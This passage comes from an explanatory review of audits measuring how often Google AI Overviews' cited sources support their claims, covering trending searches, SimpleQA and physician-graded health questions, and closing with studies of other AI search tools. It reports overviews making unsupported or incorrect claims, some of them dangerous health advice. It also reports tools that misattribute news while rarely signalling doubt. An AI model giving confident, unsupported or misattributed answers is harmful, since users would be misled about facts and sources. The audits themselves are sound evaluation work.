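| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. The pages give only the previous year's time and the usual length. |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. One cited page gives 2024 and another 2023. |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. The cited page describes a flyby without an orbit. |
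| Omitted | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has Coachella tickets. No cited page mentions AXS. |

Claims with the last three labels make up the 11.0% that the study counts as unsupported. In 4.1% of claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages disagreed with each other. For the other 7.0%, the checker found nothing on the subject in the text available to it.

Two annotators checked the claim extraction and the verdicts by hand. In 100 overviews, only 24 of 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six. The annotators also relabeled 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the checker had overstated how well the sources supported the claim.

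That agreement is impressive, but it leaves some doubt about the omitted claims. The annotators judged each verdict against the pages that the checker had matched to the claim, and the checker's instructions were to match no pages to an omitted claim. If the annotators didn't search the other cited pages, they could hardly have noticed support that the checker missed.

Xu and colleagues also couldn't read linked pages on social media and video sites, which are among the most cited. They calculated that if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate of doubtful claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That assumption is deliberately extreme, since it would count even claims that another cited page contradicts as supported.

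Weather searches caused a different error. An overview may take the current temperature from Google's live data and link to a forecast page, which has changed by the time the researchers download it. This is why only 48% of claims in the "Climate" category had support. The category is small, so it had little effect on the total.

### From claims to whole answers

A rate of 11% sounds much better than Oumi's 52%, but one counts claims and the other counts answers. If each claim fails with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one failure is

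$$1 - (1-q)^n .$$

With $q = 0.11$, that is 56% for seven claims and 78% for thirteen.

The formula illustrates the difference in units, but it doesn't reconcile the two studies. Failures aren't independent, because a search that returns the wrong pages can leave a whole paragraph without support. Xu and colleagues measured the share directly and found that 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, so 58.1% contained a failure, well below the predicted 78%. In 205 overviews, more than half the claims lacked support. Averaging also explains part of the gap, because a mix of short and long answers contains more fully supported ones than a set in which every answer has 13 claims. Because the extraction step missed one fact in six, the true share of overviews with a failure may be higher than 58%.

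The 56% for seven claims matches Oumi's 56% only by coincidence. Oumi's overviews had only about three claims each, and a third of those claims lacked support. For those numbers, the formula predicts that 70% of answers contain an unsupported claim. The measured share is between 52% and 61%, depending on how many of the incorrect answers also had an unsupported claim.

The two audits therefore found similar rates for whole answers but very different rates for individual claims. Oumi found unsupported claims three times as often as the other audit, and the difference between counting answers and counting claims can't explain that gap.

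### Medical questions graded against physicians' rubrics

For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote separate grading criteria for each question. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions.

The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and used HallOumi, Oumi's public model, to compare it with its cited pages. They could score only about half of the 24,060 statements. Another 20.8% were factual claims with no citation, and the rest were headings, conversational text or statements whose cited pages they couldn't fully read.

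HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the scored statements. When people checked 100 of them, however, they found that it was too strict. It had accepted only 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported, and had correctly rejected 30 of the other 33. If $s$ is the share of supported statements it accepts and $t$ the share of unsupported ones it rejects, the true rate can be estimated from the observed one:

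$$\text{corrected} = \frac{\text{observed} + t - 1}{s + t - 1} = \frac{0.471 + 0.909 - 1}{0.761 + 0.909 - 1} \approx 0.567 .$$

The cited pages probably supported about 57% of the statements that cited them, but with only 100 human judgments, the figure could be anywhere from 45% to 69%. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which did not appear on any of the cited pages.

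OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then graded the overviews against 41,180 of the physicians' criteria. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. The accuracy score understates the overviews' accuracy, because 89% of the accuracy points lost were for omissions. The physicians had also written their criteria for chatbot conversations, where answers tend to be longer.

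The results for harmful content are more worrying. The physicians had named a specific inaccurate or dangerous claim to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim. But when a question described a possible emergency, 94.9% of overviews referred the person to care with appropriate urgency.

Overviews cited no source for 17.6% of the high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones. Much of that difference came from very long questions. Among questions of 44 words or fewer, the figures were 7.5% and 4.3%.

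### Why the audits disagree

The audits used different questions, but they also gave their judges different evidence.

| | Webb | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Obscure facts | Trending searches | Health problems |
| Unit | Claim | Claim | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Evidence for each unit | The linked passages | Full text of all pages the overview cited | Full text of the pages cited for that statement |
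| Unsupported | 33% | 11.0% | 52.9% (43.3% corrected) |
| Answers with at least one unsupported unit | 52–61% | 58.1% | n/a |

Xu and colleagues gave their checker the most text, and it found the most support. If an overview cites eight pages and the fourth supports a sentence linked to the first, that sentence passes their test but fails the one used for health questions. If the evidence is two paragraphs below the linked passage, the sentence passes their test but fails Oumi's. The stricter rules better reflect what a reader sees after clicking the link beside a sentence and looking at the highlighted text, while the looser rule is better for judging whether the overview as a whole misrepresents its sources.

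The judges probably account for some of the gap too. If HallOumi++ made errors at the same rates as the public version did on health statements, the correction above would raise Oumi's support rate from 67% to 86%, close to the 89% from trending searches. HallOumi++ is a newer model and Oumi's small check found fewer errors, so this calculation only illustrates how much a judge's errors can change the result. Agnoli and colleagues presented their 47.1% and Oumi's 67% as results from the same classifier, but the figures came from different versions and aren't directly comparable.

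### Whether better sources would help

Xu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that source quality and support are "largely independent", but they report no direct test of this. If they are right, Google can't fix the problem by citing better websites. Their figures by category suggest some connection, since the five categories with the most support (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) are all among the six with the most credible sources. They also observe that support tends to be higher where authoritative articles on a topic exist. But comparing categories can't show whether source quality and support are related within a single overview, so the question remains open.

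Citing credible websites doesn't ensure that they support an overview's claims. The websites cited in overviews had an average credibility of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the first page, but one claim in nine still lacked support.

For health questions, by contrast, pages cited in overviews scored slightly lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six quality criteria, such as whether the page came from a qualified author or institution. The different baselines may explain this. Xu and colleagues compared overviews with the whole first page, where 41% of links led to user-generated content, including social media and video sites, while the top five results for a health question are often from hospitals and government agencies. The advantage for overviews also disappeared when Xu and colleagues used a measure based on links between news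 sites.

An overview can also have full support from an invented page, such as the one about hot-dog-eating journalists.

Overviews could also reduce the supply of good pages. At least half of the cited pages carry advertising, and their publishers lose income when people read the summary instead. Xu and colleagues warn that if publishers respond by producing less, overviews will have to rely more on user-generated content.

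### Whether the answers come from memory

If a model answers from its parametric knowledge and the system attaches links afterwards, the answer can be right even if the links don't support it. GopherCite wrote its claims before choosing its quotes, and Magesh and colleagues suspect something similar in Westlaw's tool. Agnoli and colleagues propose adding links afterwards as one explanation for why citation support had no relationship with the physicians' scores. The correlation was 0.01, and overviews without citations scored as well as the others.

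That result is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the lost points were for omissions, and an overview can leave out half of what a physician would include even when its sources support every sentence. Both scores also came from imperfect automatic judges, and random errors in either would pull the correlation toward zero. To test the idea properly, the researchers would have to check whether the false statements in particular lacked support.

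Other evidence fits the memory explanation better. Gemini 3 can apparently answer around 70% of questions like SimpleQA's without search, so most of the 91% that overviews got right could have come from its weights, though about 20 points probably couldn't. Sources also supported the answers less often after Google switched to Gemini 3, as one would expect if a model that stores more facts relies less on retrieved text. But Gemini 3 may instead have added more unsupported details to its answers, and Webb suggests that newer reasoning models may hallucinate more.

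The difference between trending searches and SimpleQA also suggests that Gemini 3 sometimes answers from memory. Many of the trending searches concerned events of March and April 2026, such as the Oscars and the Artemis II launch, which the model had probably not seen in training. It had to get those facts from search, and 89% of its claims had support. On SimpleQA, which asks about older facts that the model may remember, only 67% of its claims had support. However, the two audits also used different evidence and judges, so memory may not be the reason for the difference.

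Wrong answers can show the influence of a model's memory more clearly than correct ones. When a data analyst in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the overview stated that there were no credible reports of his death. The Star reported that a Daily Mail headline about the death appeared directly below it. A model trained before Hogan died would have learned that he was alive, so this looks like a knowledge conflict in which the answer followed the model's stored knowledge instead of the retrieved text.

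A correct answer with unhelpful links may come from somewhere other than the model's memory. The temperatures in the weather overviews came from Google's live data, not from the model's weights or the linked pages. A model may also read pages that it doesn't cite, or use part of a cited page outside the linked passage. Webb acknowledges that Oumi could not see the text Gemini received.

Google could determine where the unsupported claims came from by comparing each overview with the text that was in the model's context when it wrote the overview. Outsiders can run a rougher test by asking a similar Gemini model the same questions with search turned off. If that model still makes the unsupported claims, they probably came from memory. Agnoli and colleagues recommend a comparison of this kind.

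### Other search tools and news assistants

Other AI search tools also cite sources unreliably. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight of them excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the article, its publisher, its date and its web address. Fortune (2025) reports that the tools failed more than half the time. Perplexity was wrong on 37% of the excerpts and Grok 3 on 94%. The tools also rarely expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signaled a lack of confidence only 15 times.

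These rates aren't comparable with those for AI Overviews, because the Tow Center gave the tools excerpts and asked for the source of each. A tool could fail that test and still answer a factual question correctly. But the test isolates a skill that every citation depends on, and it needed no AI judge because each excerpt had one right source.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) came closer to measuring ordinary use. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and graded about 3,000 answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Users in Search Arena rewarded citations whether or not they were relevant, so users may well miss the sourcing problems.
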